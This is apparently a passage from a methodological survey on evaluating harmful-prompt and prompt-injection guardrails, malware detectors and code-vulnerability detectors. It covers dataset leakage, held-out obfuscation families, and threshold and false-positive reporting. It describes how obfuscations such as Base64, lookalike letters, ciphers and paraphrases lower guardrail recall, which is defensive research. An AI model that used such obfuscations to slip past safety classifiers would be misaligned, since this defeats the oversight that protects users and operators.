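Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. Official test sets were no better than cross-validation at revealing the problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on them because the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts.

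The individual results behind the average vary widely. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a similar set. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. A good result on one held-out dataset is therefore poor evidence that a probe will do well on another.

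Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling scores across datasets. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing from every probe. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. A probe could therefore rank the prompts within its dataset well and still lower the pooled AUC. This would still matter in real use, because an operator has to set one threshold for traffic from many sources.

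Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change with a dataset held out (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
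| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Switching off features identified as shortcuts (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The original probes already used class balancing, so it was hardly a new attempt. The most informative failure was removing the directions that identify the dataset. By comparison, removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, which suggests the probe uses some of the same information to recognise datasets and attacks. Fomin tuned the remedies reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

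He also doesn't claim to have proved that shortcuts cause the gap. Switching off the 14 Llama features he had identified as shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attackers, and its results depend on the choice of datasets. The test will understate how much performance falls in real use if the datasets were made using similar methods, and it could overstate or understate the fall if they are unlike real traffic.

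### When the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. A detector can label the prompts in these datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. For example, the Enron dataset consists of ordinary company emails, so a detector can get all of them right by learning what company emails look like.

A detector could score well on the data in Fomin's paper by recognising which dataset each prompt came from, without using any information about what the prompt asks for. Based on the paper's dataset sizes and class shares, always choosing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would give an AUC of about 0.97, which is higher than any of the probes achieved with a dataset held out.

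Evaluators can check whether a detector could use this route by training another classifier to predict which dataset each example came from. Fomin's classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets and about 14% for always choosing the largest. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components. With the raw activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

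A high score on this check shows that a classifier can tell the datasets apart, but not that the detector relies on the differences. Datasets can also differ for good reasons, such as containing different kinds of attack. But if each dataset is also mostly harmful or mostly benign, a random split can't show whether the detector recognises attacks or datasets. Repeating the check on benign examples alone helps, because the classifier then can't use differences between harmful and benign content.

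The best remedy is to collect both classes from each source. This doesn't guarantee that a random split is reliable, since the accuracy gap was still 12.5 points across five of Fomin's mixed datasets. Holding out a single-class dataset can also make the test unfairly hard. Without Enron, most of the remaining emails in his benchmark are attacks, so a probe may learn to treat emails as suspicious. That could help explain why the Llama probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when it had not trained on any.

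### Splitting by date

Malware researchers often have dates for their examples, so they can run a more realistic test by training on older examples and testing on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared ten-fold cross-validation with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years, using 129,728 Android apps. Its extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The table gives F1 scores with about 10% malware in both training and test data.

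| Study | Detector | Cross-validation | Train on 2014, test on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 2018 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 2024 | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 2024 | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Cross-validation usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, whereas a detector in real use will face families that didn't exist when it was trained. F1 therefore falls partly because the detector no longer has leaked information and partly because the task is harder. Cross-validation can still estimate how the detector would perform if malware stopped changing.

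Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules. All training examples must be older than all test examples. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates, or a detector may separate old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for a recently introduced Android function. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware.

The share of malware in the test data can change F1 a lot. MaMaDroid, trained on data with 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malware, and 0.96 when 90% were. A rule that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the test set with 90% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% because estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, but Kan and colleagues warn against treating 10% as universal. In software downloads, for example, most web addresses are malicious.

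Researchers working with prompts can also split their data by date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of dated prompts, both harmless and jailbreaks, so evaluators can train on earlier months and test on later ones. When a script obfuscates a prompt, the original prompt may be much older than the script. Evaluators should record both dates, because a new prompt in a well-known encoding isn't a new kind of attack.

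### Searching for near-duplicates

Separate datasets can contain the same material. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined nine public collections of photographs of electronic waste and found that 42% of the images were exact or altered copies of others in the same collection. Among the 79,738 images left after removing exact duplicates, 49% had a near-duplicate in another collection, mainly because three collections were versions of one another. Holding out one of those three for testing would leave many of its photographs in the training data. The problem is milder in Fomin's benchmark, where 10.5% of the prompts are exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign.

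For images, Lobandi and colleagues reduced each photograph to a 64-bit code that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, then grouped images whose codes differed from a central image's in at most six bits. They measured leakage as the share of test images with a group member in training, which was 75% with a random split and zero when they assigned each whole group to either training or test.

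For text, *Gate AI* (2026) compares the overlapping five-character sequences in each pair of prompts. It groups two prompts if they share at least 80% of their combined distinct sequences. This method works well for lightly edited copies but poorly for obfuscated ones. A 100-character prompt has 96 such sequences, and replacing one letter in the middle changes five of them. Three replacements spaced well apart lower the overlap to 81 of 111 sequences, or 73%, so this method would miss the copy. Encoding a prompt in Base64 leaves almost no overlap with the original.

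To find overlap between training and test sets, evaluators should compare the texts as they were before obfuscation, or decode and normalise the obfuscated versions first. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) standardises Unicode characters and spaces before looking for duplicates, but standard Unicode normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into its Latin lookalike. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that their search couldn't find overlap hidden by translation or obfuscation. Recording which original each example came from is more reliable than any search.

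Grouping can also merge unrelated examples. *Gate AI* links prompts in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in one group. When Lobandi and colleagues tried chaining, it merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group. A long jailbreak template could similarly cause unrelated requests to be grouped together, which is useful for holding out the template but not for counting independent requests.

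The amount of overlap doesn't show how much it raises the score. In the e-waste study, putting near-duplicates of test images in training raised accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. This is probably because the model gave both copies the same wrong label, so a classifier was marked correct when it repeated the error. The risk is particularly relevant to detectors whose training and test labels come from the same antivirus engines or language model.

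Retraining without the training examples that overlap with the tests is the most direct way to measure how much they affect the score. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, reports that some software tools in the training data closely resembled tools in the tests. Removing the training examples with those tools and retraining caused no systematic fall in performance, so the similar tools probably didn't explain the original score.

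### Detectors with unknown training data

Evaluators can't control what a published detector was trained on, and its developers may not have listed their sources. Akhi, for example, suspects that ProtectAI v2 was trained on a broader range of attacks than his own detector, so the encoded attacks he held out may not have been new to ProtectAI v2.

The safest approach is to write new requests after the detector's release, provided that the developers don't update it during the test. The detector can't have memorised these requests, but it may have been trained on the same obfuscation. The evaluator can also compare recall on the new requests with recall on an older public set of the same kind. Much lower recall on the new requests would suggest that the detector had seen the public set, although the new requests could also be harder. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes a similar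 comparison from 2019. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by the original method, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The paper attributes this to years of reusing the old test set, but slightly harder photographs could have the same effect.

If new examples are impractical, the evaluator should say that the overlap between test and training data is unknown. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown. A poor result is still useful when the overlap is unknown, because leakage usually raises scores. A detector that misses most Base64 prompts has a weakness whether or not it trained on them. A high score, however, can't support a claim about unfamiliar obfuscations.

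### Choosing models and thresholds without the test set

Test material can also influence a detector when its developers use test results to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions that all have a true recall of 80%, and test each on 400 harmful prompts. Each result would have a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 84% on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because the versions share test prompts and tend to make similar mistakes. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured this effect across 2,047 datasets and found that using test results to choose models, settings or random seeds raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.045.

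Developers therefore need a validation set for these choices. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings for image classifiers that must work in a new domain, such as a different style of picture. The figures are averages over seven datasets for classifiers trained without any special method for generalisation.

| Data used to choose the settings | Average accuracy in the new domain |
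|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% |
| Each training domain in turn, held out as a whole | 63.8% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% |

Using the test domain to choose settings raised accuracy by about 2 points, and from 51.8% to 70.2% for one method on an artificial dataset of coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods. They argue that anyone who proposes a method for generalising to new domains should also specify how to choose its settings without test data.

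In an obfuscation test, the validation set should differ from the test set in the same way future attacks will differ from the training data. An evaluator with five obfuscation families could train on three, choose the model and threshold on the fourth, and test once on the fifth. If she also used the fifth family for validation, it would no longer be held out, even if the prompts were entirely different. Holding out whole groups for validation doesn't always lead to better choices (see the 63.8% in the table), though most of that shortfall comes from the coloured digits.

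Validation data that closely resemble the training data may be almost useless for choosing a detector's threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa-v3 detector with five random seeds and, for each, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on ordinary validation prompts. F1 on ordinary test prompts hardly varied, but the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. When a detector separates the validation classes almost perfectly, many thresholds give nearly the same F1. Those thresholds can still give very different results on obfuscated prompts, whose scores may fall between those of the two classes.

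Even careful studies can let test results influence a choice. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose which layer's activations to read by comparing the layers' accuracy on the held-out datasets. This probably made the held-out scores slightly too high, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger. Developers who change a detector after seeing its test results have turned the test set into a validation set, and they need new test examples before they can claim that the change helped.

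## Testing whether training on one obfuscation helps against another

Developers who find that a detector misses Base64 prompts can add such prompts to its training data. The detector will probably then catch more of them, but attackers can switch to another obfuscation. Evaluators can use a train-and-test grid to measure whether the training also helps against other obfuscations. They train one copy of the detector on each obfuscation, then test every copy on all of them.

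### Reading the grid

The table shows recall for a hypothetical guardrail. Its developers trained one copy on plain prompts and three others on the same plain prompts plus 1,000 obfuscated ones. They set each copy's threshold to flag 1% of plain harmless prompts and tested every copy on the same 400 harmful requests in three forms.

| Added to training | Recall on Base64 | Recall on lookalike letters | Recall on paraphrases |
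|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Base64 | **92%** | 34% | 68% |
| Lookalike letters | 12% | **90%** | 72% |
| Paraphrases | 8% | 46% | **88%** |

The bold cells on the diagonal, where training and test use the same obfuscation, average 90% recall. The six cells where the obfuscations differ average 40%, the same as the copy trained on plain prompts. Training on an obfuscation therefore raised recall on that obfuscation by 50 points but did not change average recall on the others.

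Each cell should be compared with the top cell in its column, which gives the plain copy's result. The guardrail trained on Base64 catches 68% of paraphrases and the plain copy catches 70%, so training on Base64 didn't help there. The average of all nine cells is misleading, because it is 57%, 17 points above the plain copy, but the whole improvement comes from the diagonal, where each guardrail is tested on the obfuscation it was trained on. Some cells may show real transfer, such as the rise from 40% to 46% on lookalike letters after training on paraphrases, though with 400 prompts a 6-point difference could be chance.

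The thresholds also need to stay fixed. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of Chinese machine-written text, uses the labelled test examples to choose a new threshold for every cell. It therefore reports the best accuracy each detector could have reached, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Evaluators also need a second grid showing the false positive rate on harmless prompts in each form.

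If a detector does poorly on the attack it was trained on, its results on other attacks are hard to interpret. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) reports results for detectors that were each trained on one of four attacks on a car's internal network and tested on all four. Three of the detectors caught at least 98.1% of the attack they were trained on, and none of the four caught more than 23.5% of a different attack. But the detector trained on denial-of-service attacks caught only 1.0% of those same attacks, so its failures on the other three may just mean that it had learned little.

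Perfect scores are also hard to interpret. *BASIS* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 for every combination of six types of prompt injection. The probes may have learned something general about injections, or the attacks may share a feature that the clean prompts happen to lack. The paper therefore compares log-loss, which also penalises a detector for being unsure or confidently wrong. Log-loss was about 0.15 to 0.27 for probes trained on one type and 0.03 to 0.04 for a probe trained on all six. The six-type probe had been trained on every type of attack in the test, so its lower loss does not show how well it would detect unseen attacks. For this reason, *NeuroTrace* (2026), which studies manipulated images, does not call a detector trained on such a mixture "attack-agnostic".

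### Eleven code changes, six detectors

Risse and Böhme built a grid of this kind for detectors of security flaws in source code. They used 11 changes that don't affect how a program behaves. Some rename a function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, or move the code into a separate function. Others add or remove comments, or insert white space, code that never runs, or a call to an extra function. The eleventh applies one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function.

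The researchers tested six language models specialised for code: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. They used two datasets, CodeXGLUE/Devign (26,400 C functions, 45.6% of them vulnerable) and VulDeePecker (61,600 samples of C and C++, 28.7% vulnerable). For each model and dataset, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the model on ordinary code and score it on the ordinary test set.
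2. Apply one change to every test function and score the same model again.
3. Apply that change to every training function too, retrain, and score the new model on the changed test set.
4. Score the retrained model on test sets with each of the other ten changes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 11 changes, and average the differences from the score in step 1.

This gives 11 cells with matching changes and 110 with different ones. The table shows averages over the six models.

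| Training code | Test code | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.657 | 0.872 |
| Ordinary | Changed | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Changed | Changed in the same way | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Changed | Changed in a different way | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Risse and Böhme report that training on the same change used in testing restored 69.0% of the lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different change made the loss larger on average, by 30.2% on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. These percentages look large because the original losses were small. On CodeXGLUE, restoring 69.0% of the loss raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

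The 77.5% is especially easy to misread because it appears to be an average of the six models' own percentages, so a model that lost almost nothing counts as much as one that lost a lot. CoTexT's loss, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. The average loss across the models was 37% larger, at 0.059 compared with 0.043. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less after training on a different change.

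The averages also combine trivial changes with damaging ones. Inserting white space lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, while adding a call to an extra function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. A developer worried about attackers should care more about the damaging changes, since an attacker can choose which change to use.

The evidence that training on a different change doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurts. All six models lost more accuracy on CodeXGLUE after such training, so the pattern is probably not chance. But the algorithm changes every function in the training set, and some of the extra loss could come from retraining without any ordinary code. Developers would normally keep the original examples and add the changed ones.

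Risse and Böhme also trained on a random mixture of changes that excluded the one in the test. This restored part of the lost accuracy, which they had expected because the mixture contains close relatives of the tested change, such as other ways of adding comments. Variety may also help, but testing that would require excluding all the relatives together. Stimberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 19 image obfuscations, and this variety alone barely improved its performance on the three held-out ones.

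### Changes that should alter the answer

A detector that flagged every function would seem perfectly robust to all 11 changes, because its answer would never change. Risse and Böhme therefore added a test in which the right answer changes, using their pairs of vulnerable functions and patched versions. The six models, trained on ordinary data, averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set and 43.4% on the pairs. Their average false positive rate rose from 13.1% to 64.9%.

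A model that gave the same answer to both functions in every pair would score exactly 50%. VulBERTa, PLBart and CoTexT were close to that, at 50.3% to 52.7%. The other three scored between 29.4% and 41.4%, so they must have responded to the patches, but in the wrong direction. Training on pairs raised average accuracy on new pairs to 59.8%, but the same models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test set.

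Wrong labels probably explain some of the difficulty. When the researchers checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, they confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and couldn't decide on the other 9. If neither of two versions of a function is vulnerable, a correct detector would classify both the same way.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found that in nine out of ten papers they surveyed, the task was to decide whether a single function contains a security flaw. A human expert would often want to see the code that calls the function before deciding. If the answer depends on that code, a detector that is given only the function can't reliably get it right. The poor results on pairs may therefore be due to how researchers set up the task as well as to the models' reliance on shortcuts.

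### Do larger models do better?

The six models in the original study are small by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters on vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones. The trained models flagged about 97% of vulnerable functions, but also 94% to 95% of the patched versions. Their F1 on this test was 72% to 73%, the same as a rule that flagged everything would score.

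Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced these false positives, but mostly by making the models flag less of everything. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 64.6% of patched functions, down from 94.4%, but its recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes vulnerable functions from patched ones, grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points. Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to seven harmless code changes, which lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points without it and mostly by no more than 1.1 points with it.

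In other studies, the loss in performance depends on the change and the model. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse after four changes to conditions and loops. For the detector in *LLMxCPG* (2025), similar changes lowered precision but raised recall on one dataset. Evaluators who measured only recall on that dataset would have concluded that the changes helped the detector.

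The strongest models can handle simple obfuscation in some tasks. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate short programs into Python. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of the ordinary programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. But translating a few lines of code is much easier than finding a flaw in a large program, and the models may have seen these well-known test problems during training.

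*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on whole codebases, where they had to find a flaw and produce an input that triggered it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code, 45.0% after standard obfuscations such as renaming, and 36.8% after rewrites modelled on changes programmers make in ordinary work, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. The researchers had picked tasks that this model could already solve in their original form, which may exaggerate both falls but shouldn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of change.

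Telling the model which change had been made recovered 25.9 points on the standard obfuscations but only 3.5 on the natural rewrites. Familiarity with an obfuscation may therefore help less when the obfuscation can take many forms. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained a model on one change and tested it on another, so it is still unclear whether training transfers better in large models.

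Grids for other kinds of detector show that transfer is possible. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors of manipulated images on two attacks and tested them on four others. The paper's own method reached 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy, and an older method, FS, reached 89.5% to 94.5%. Another method, MAD, was right only about half the time. All three were trained and tested on the same attacks, so poor transfer depends partly on the detector, and a result for one detector shouldn't be cited as a fact about the obfuscations.

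### Adding obfuscated malware to the training data

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding obfuscated programs to the training data makes a Windows malware detector work better on data from other sources. They trained one set of detectors on two standard collections, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, and a second set on those two plus ERMDS, a collection of about 106,000 files designed to cover source-code obfuscation, obfuscation of compiled programs, and packing.

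They then tested the detectors on outside datasets. TRITIUM contains malware found in ordinary use, INFERNO contains malware made with the tools of professional attackers, and SOREL-20M is a very large general collection. ERMDS served as a fourth outside dataset for detectors that weren't trained on it. The table gives results for LightGBM, which did best on test data from the training sources.

| Test data | AUC without ERMDS in training | AUC with ERMDS | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
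|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM | 0.998 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO | 0.977 | 0.984 | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 0.949 | 0.654 | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS | 0.550 | – | 9.4% | – |

Without obfuscated training data, LightGBM did little better than guessing on ERMDS. Adding ERMDS to its training data made almost no difference on TRITIUM and INFERNO, but lowered its AUC on SOREL-20M by almost 0.3. The size of this drop depends on the algorithm. The highest AUC any detector reached on SOREL-20M was 0.954 without ERMDS and 0.848 with it. *Efficient Malware Detection with Optimized Learning on High-Dimensional Features* (2025), an earlier study with a similar method, trained with ERMDS and used only INFERNO and TRITIUM as outside tests, where this drop would hardly show.

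Two of the paper's other figures need care. LightGBM's F1 on ERMDS was 83.7%, which seems to contradict the AUC of 0.550. The paper lists 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files, but the F1 makes sense only if those counts are swapped. If they are, flagging every file as malicious would give an F1 of 83.5%. On INFERNO, adding ERMDS to the training data seems to cut recall from 81.9% to 45.2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. INFERNO has only 1,432 benign files, so that rate allows only one false positive, and a single unusual file could explain the whole drop.

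The results show that adding obfuscated training data can make a detector perform worse on other datasets, but obfuscation may not be the cause, because ERMDS also comes from a different source and a later period than the other training data. A useful control would be to add the same number of unobfuscated files from that source and period instead. None of the outside datasets shows how the detectors trained with ERMDS handle a specific obfuscation that ERMDS lacks.

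Some malware detectors can handle an unfamiliar obfuscation tool without training on obfuscated examples. *LFreeDA* (2025) reports that its detector, trained on unobfuscated malware, lost only about 1% to 3.5% accuracy when the test malware had gone through Hyperion, a program that encrypts other programs. Testing with one tool can't establish the lower bound on robustness to new obfuscations that the paper claims, because another tool might reduce accuracy more. *DMLDroid* (2025), on Android malware, acknowledges the same limitation in its test.

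### How quickly a detector can be updated

If training rarely helps against unfamiliar obfuscations, a provider can watch for new ones and retrain the detector after each discovery. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) recommends continual updates because a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful prompts but did much worse on versions in Base64, code and a jailbreak template. A test of such updates measures how much a detector improves after seeing a few examples of an obfuscation, not how robust it is to obfuscations it has never seen.

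Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested guardrail updates against six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, prompts filled with examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers, and conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request. For each strategy, they took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. They then trained a guardrail on these prompts and ordinary harmless ones.

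The best method cut the success rate of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used unseen variants. Averaged over both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the generated prompts and about 1.3% of the time when the researchers generated the full 1,000 per strategy.

The variants that the paper calls "out-of-distribution" are close to what the guardrail had seen. For example, training for the cipher strategy used the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the test used Morse code. All six strategies in the test also appeared in training, so the study provides no evidence about new strategies. To test that, the researchers could have updated the guardrail on five strategies and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each one.

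Peng and colleagues chose the threshold so that the guardrail would refuse as many harmless prompts as before. They measured refusals on real ChatGPT conversations, which probably contain few harmless messages in ciphers or Morse code. Their test could therefore miss the problem seen in Akhi's detector, which flagged nearly all harmless encoded prompts after 24 extra attacks. They also trained the guardrail on harmless prompts from the same collection, which they think partly explains its low refusal rate.

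Later systems automate more of the process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches the web for new jailbreaks and adds attacks it missed to a store of known examples. In a test of updates from feedback, its average detection rate reached 80.0% after 90 adversarial prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guardrail that its operators updated six times while it was in use. The threats in the paper include three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not addressed.

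If the operator keeps old versions of the detector, they can test each one on the attacks that prompted its update, to measure how well the repair worked, and on attacks that appeared later, to measure how well it generalises. For each update, the operator should also record how many examples it needed, how long it took, whether the detector still catches older attacks, and how many harmless inputs of the same form as the new attacks it now flags.

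### Choosing families that overlap

The results of a grid depend on which obfuscations count as different. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found 94 code changes that preserve a program's meaning, so any set of 11 is a small sample. Many of the 94 are bound to be similar to one another, so an evaluator could train on one way of inserting a comment, test on another, and report good results on an "unseen" change.

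Attacks with different names can share a mechanism. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that steal data through side effects of a processor's design. It treats CacheOut as a new attack because researchers disclosed it after the detector was developed. But CacheOut leaks data through the same channel as SpectreV2, an older attack. Catching it is good evidence that the detector can handle a new attack that uses a known channel, but weak evidence about attacks that use a different one.

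*FeatureLens* (2025) has a similar problem with images. It reports an average accuracy of 95.22% across combinations of four attacks, including FGSM and PGD. PGD is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps, so transfer between them is much less surprising than transfer between unrelated attacks. The paper also counts 16 combinations with different training and test attacks, but four attacks give only 12. The other four must train and test on the same attack, so they belong on the diagonal of the train-test table.

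Evaluators can group obfuscations by what they change. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) groups source code obfuscations by whether they change the layout, the way data moves through the program, or the order in which instructions run. Zhu and colleagues started from real edits. They had a language model describe each edit, grouped similar descriptions automatically, then inspected the groups and merged those that overlapped, which produced 48 categories. Automatic grouping is useful for long lists, but two obfuscations with similar descriptions can still affect a detector differently.

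If evaluators group the obfuscations into families after seeing the scores, they may merge two families because training on one helped against the other. The grid will then no longer show that transfer, and the remaining families will seem more independent than they are.

When families overlap, evaluators can classify each test obfuscation by the training obfuscation it is most closely related to. The table shows this classification for a guardrail trained on plain prompts, Base64 and lookalike letters.

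| Test obfuscation | Closest relative in training | How to report the result |
|---|---|---|
| Base32 | Base64, which also rewrites the whole text in a limited alphabet | New obfuscation, known family |
| Digits in place of letters | Lookalike letters, which also replace single characters | New obfuscation, known family |
| Paraphrase | None | New family |
| Paraphrase, then Base64 | Base64 | New combination with a known step |
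| ROT13 | Base64 or lookalike letters, depending on the grouping | Separately, with the reason for the choice |

Holding out a whole family also means removing every combination that contains one of its members. In this example, holding out encodings means removing Base64 and any prompt that someone paraphrased and then encoded. The same applies to random mixtures, such as the eleventh change in Risse and Böhme's study. It applies each of the other ten changes to about a tenth of the functions, so a model trained on it has already seen all ten. If their averages count training on this mixture and testing on one of the ten as "different" changes, transfer between separate changes may be even weaker than they report.

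Sometimes so many obfuscations share a step that they can't be divided cleanly into families. It is then better to report separate results for obfuscations closely and distantly related to the training ones than to force each into one family. An evaluator with enough families should hold out each in turn and publish every result, because a single held-out family may be unusually easy or hard.

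## Scoring the split

Recall on an adversarial split depends heavily on the threshold, as the results for Reflex-Guard showed, so evaluators should compare detectors at the same false positive rate.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Suppose a detector's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores on obfuscated harmful prompts have the same spread but a mean of 2. The table shows how recall depends on the threshold.

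| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% raises the same detector's recall from 37% to 76%, while its AUC stays at 0.92. If one paper reported the 37% and another the 76%, readers might think the second paper's detector was much better.

Small differences in the false positive rate also matter. *DecipherGuard* (2025) presents a guardrail against obfuscated jailbreaks. The guardrail flagged 1.12% of 2,000 safe prompts, while LlamaGuard flagged 0.13%. In the example above, the same difference would raise recall from 16% to 39%, so some of the new guardrail's advantage could come from its threshold. The extra false positives lower the paper's combined score, √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)), by only about 0.5%. A fairer comparison would set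 both thresholds to flag 1% of the safe prompts. Matching them at 0.13% would make the result depend on two or three prompts.

If one detector answers only yes or no, an evaluator can measure its false positive rate and set the other detector's threshold to match. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim left outside detectors at their default thresholds, so they compared recall and false positive rates only within groups of similarly tuned detectors. For the detectors they trained themselves, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1. None gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on security-related prompts from public collections, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the failure.

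### Which harmless examples set the rate

Obfuscation may also raise the scores of harmless prompts. If it raises their mean from 0 to 1 in the example, the results depend on which harmless prompts the evaluator uses to set the threshold.

| Threshold flags 1% of | Plain harmless flagged | Obfuscated harmless flagged | Obfuscated harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless prompts | 1% | 9% | 37% |
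| Obfuscated harmless prompts | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |

Setting the threshold on plain prompts shows how the detector would perform in ordinary use, where most traffic is plain and the operator uses one threshold for everything. Setting it on obfuscated prompts shows how well the detector distinguishes harmful from harmless content when both are obfuscated. A detector that only recognises encoded text could have perfect recall with a threshold set on plain prompts but would fail with one set on encoded prompts.

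For most claims, the main result should use a threshold set on plain validation prompts and be reported with the false positive rate on obfuscated harmless prompts. Recall at 1% false positives on the obfuscated prompts is a useful second result. It also matters in ordinary use if the provider can recognise encoded prompts and apply a separate threshold to them.

A threshold set on one kind of harmless text may give a very different false positive rate on another. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of 399 ordinary harmless prompts. At those thresholds, the detectors flagged 2.7%, 14.5% and 39.7% of 778 harmless emails and tables. None of these documents was obfuscated, so the change of source was enough to raise the false positive rate.

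Biswas also used a general language model as a detector, and its rate moved the other way. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, but it missed 80.5% of attacks that hid an instruction in a document for the chatbot to change the form of its answer, for example to reply in emoji. Its AUC on these attacks was 0.909, so it usually ranked them above harmless documents, but the threshold was too high for this kind of text.

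The validation set also needs to be large enough to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A 1% rate on 399 prompts is about four false positives, and the 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 399 runs from 0.4% to 2.5%. In the normal-distribution example, false positive rates in that range correspond to recall between 25% and 52%.

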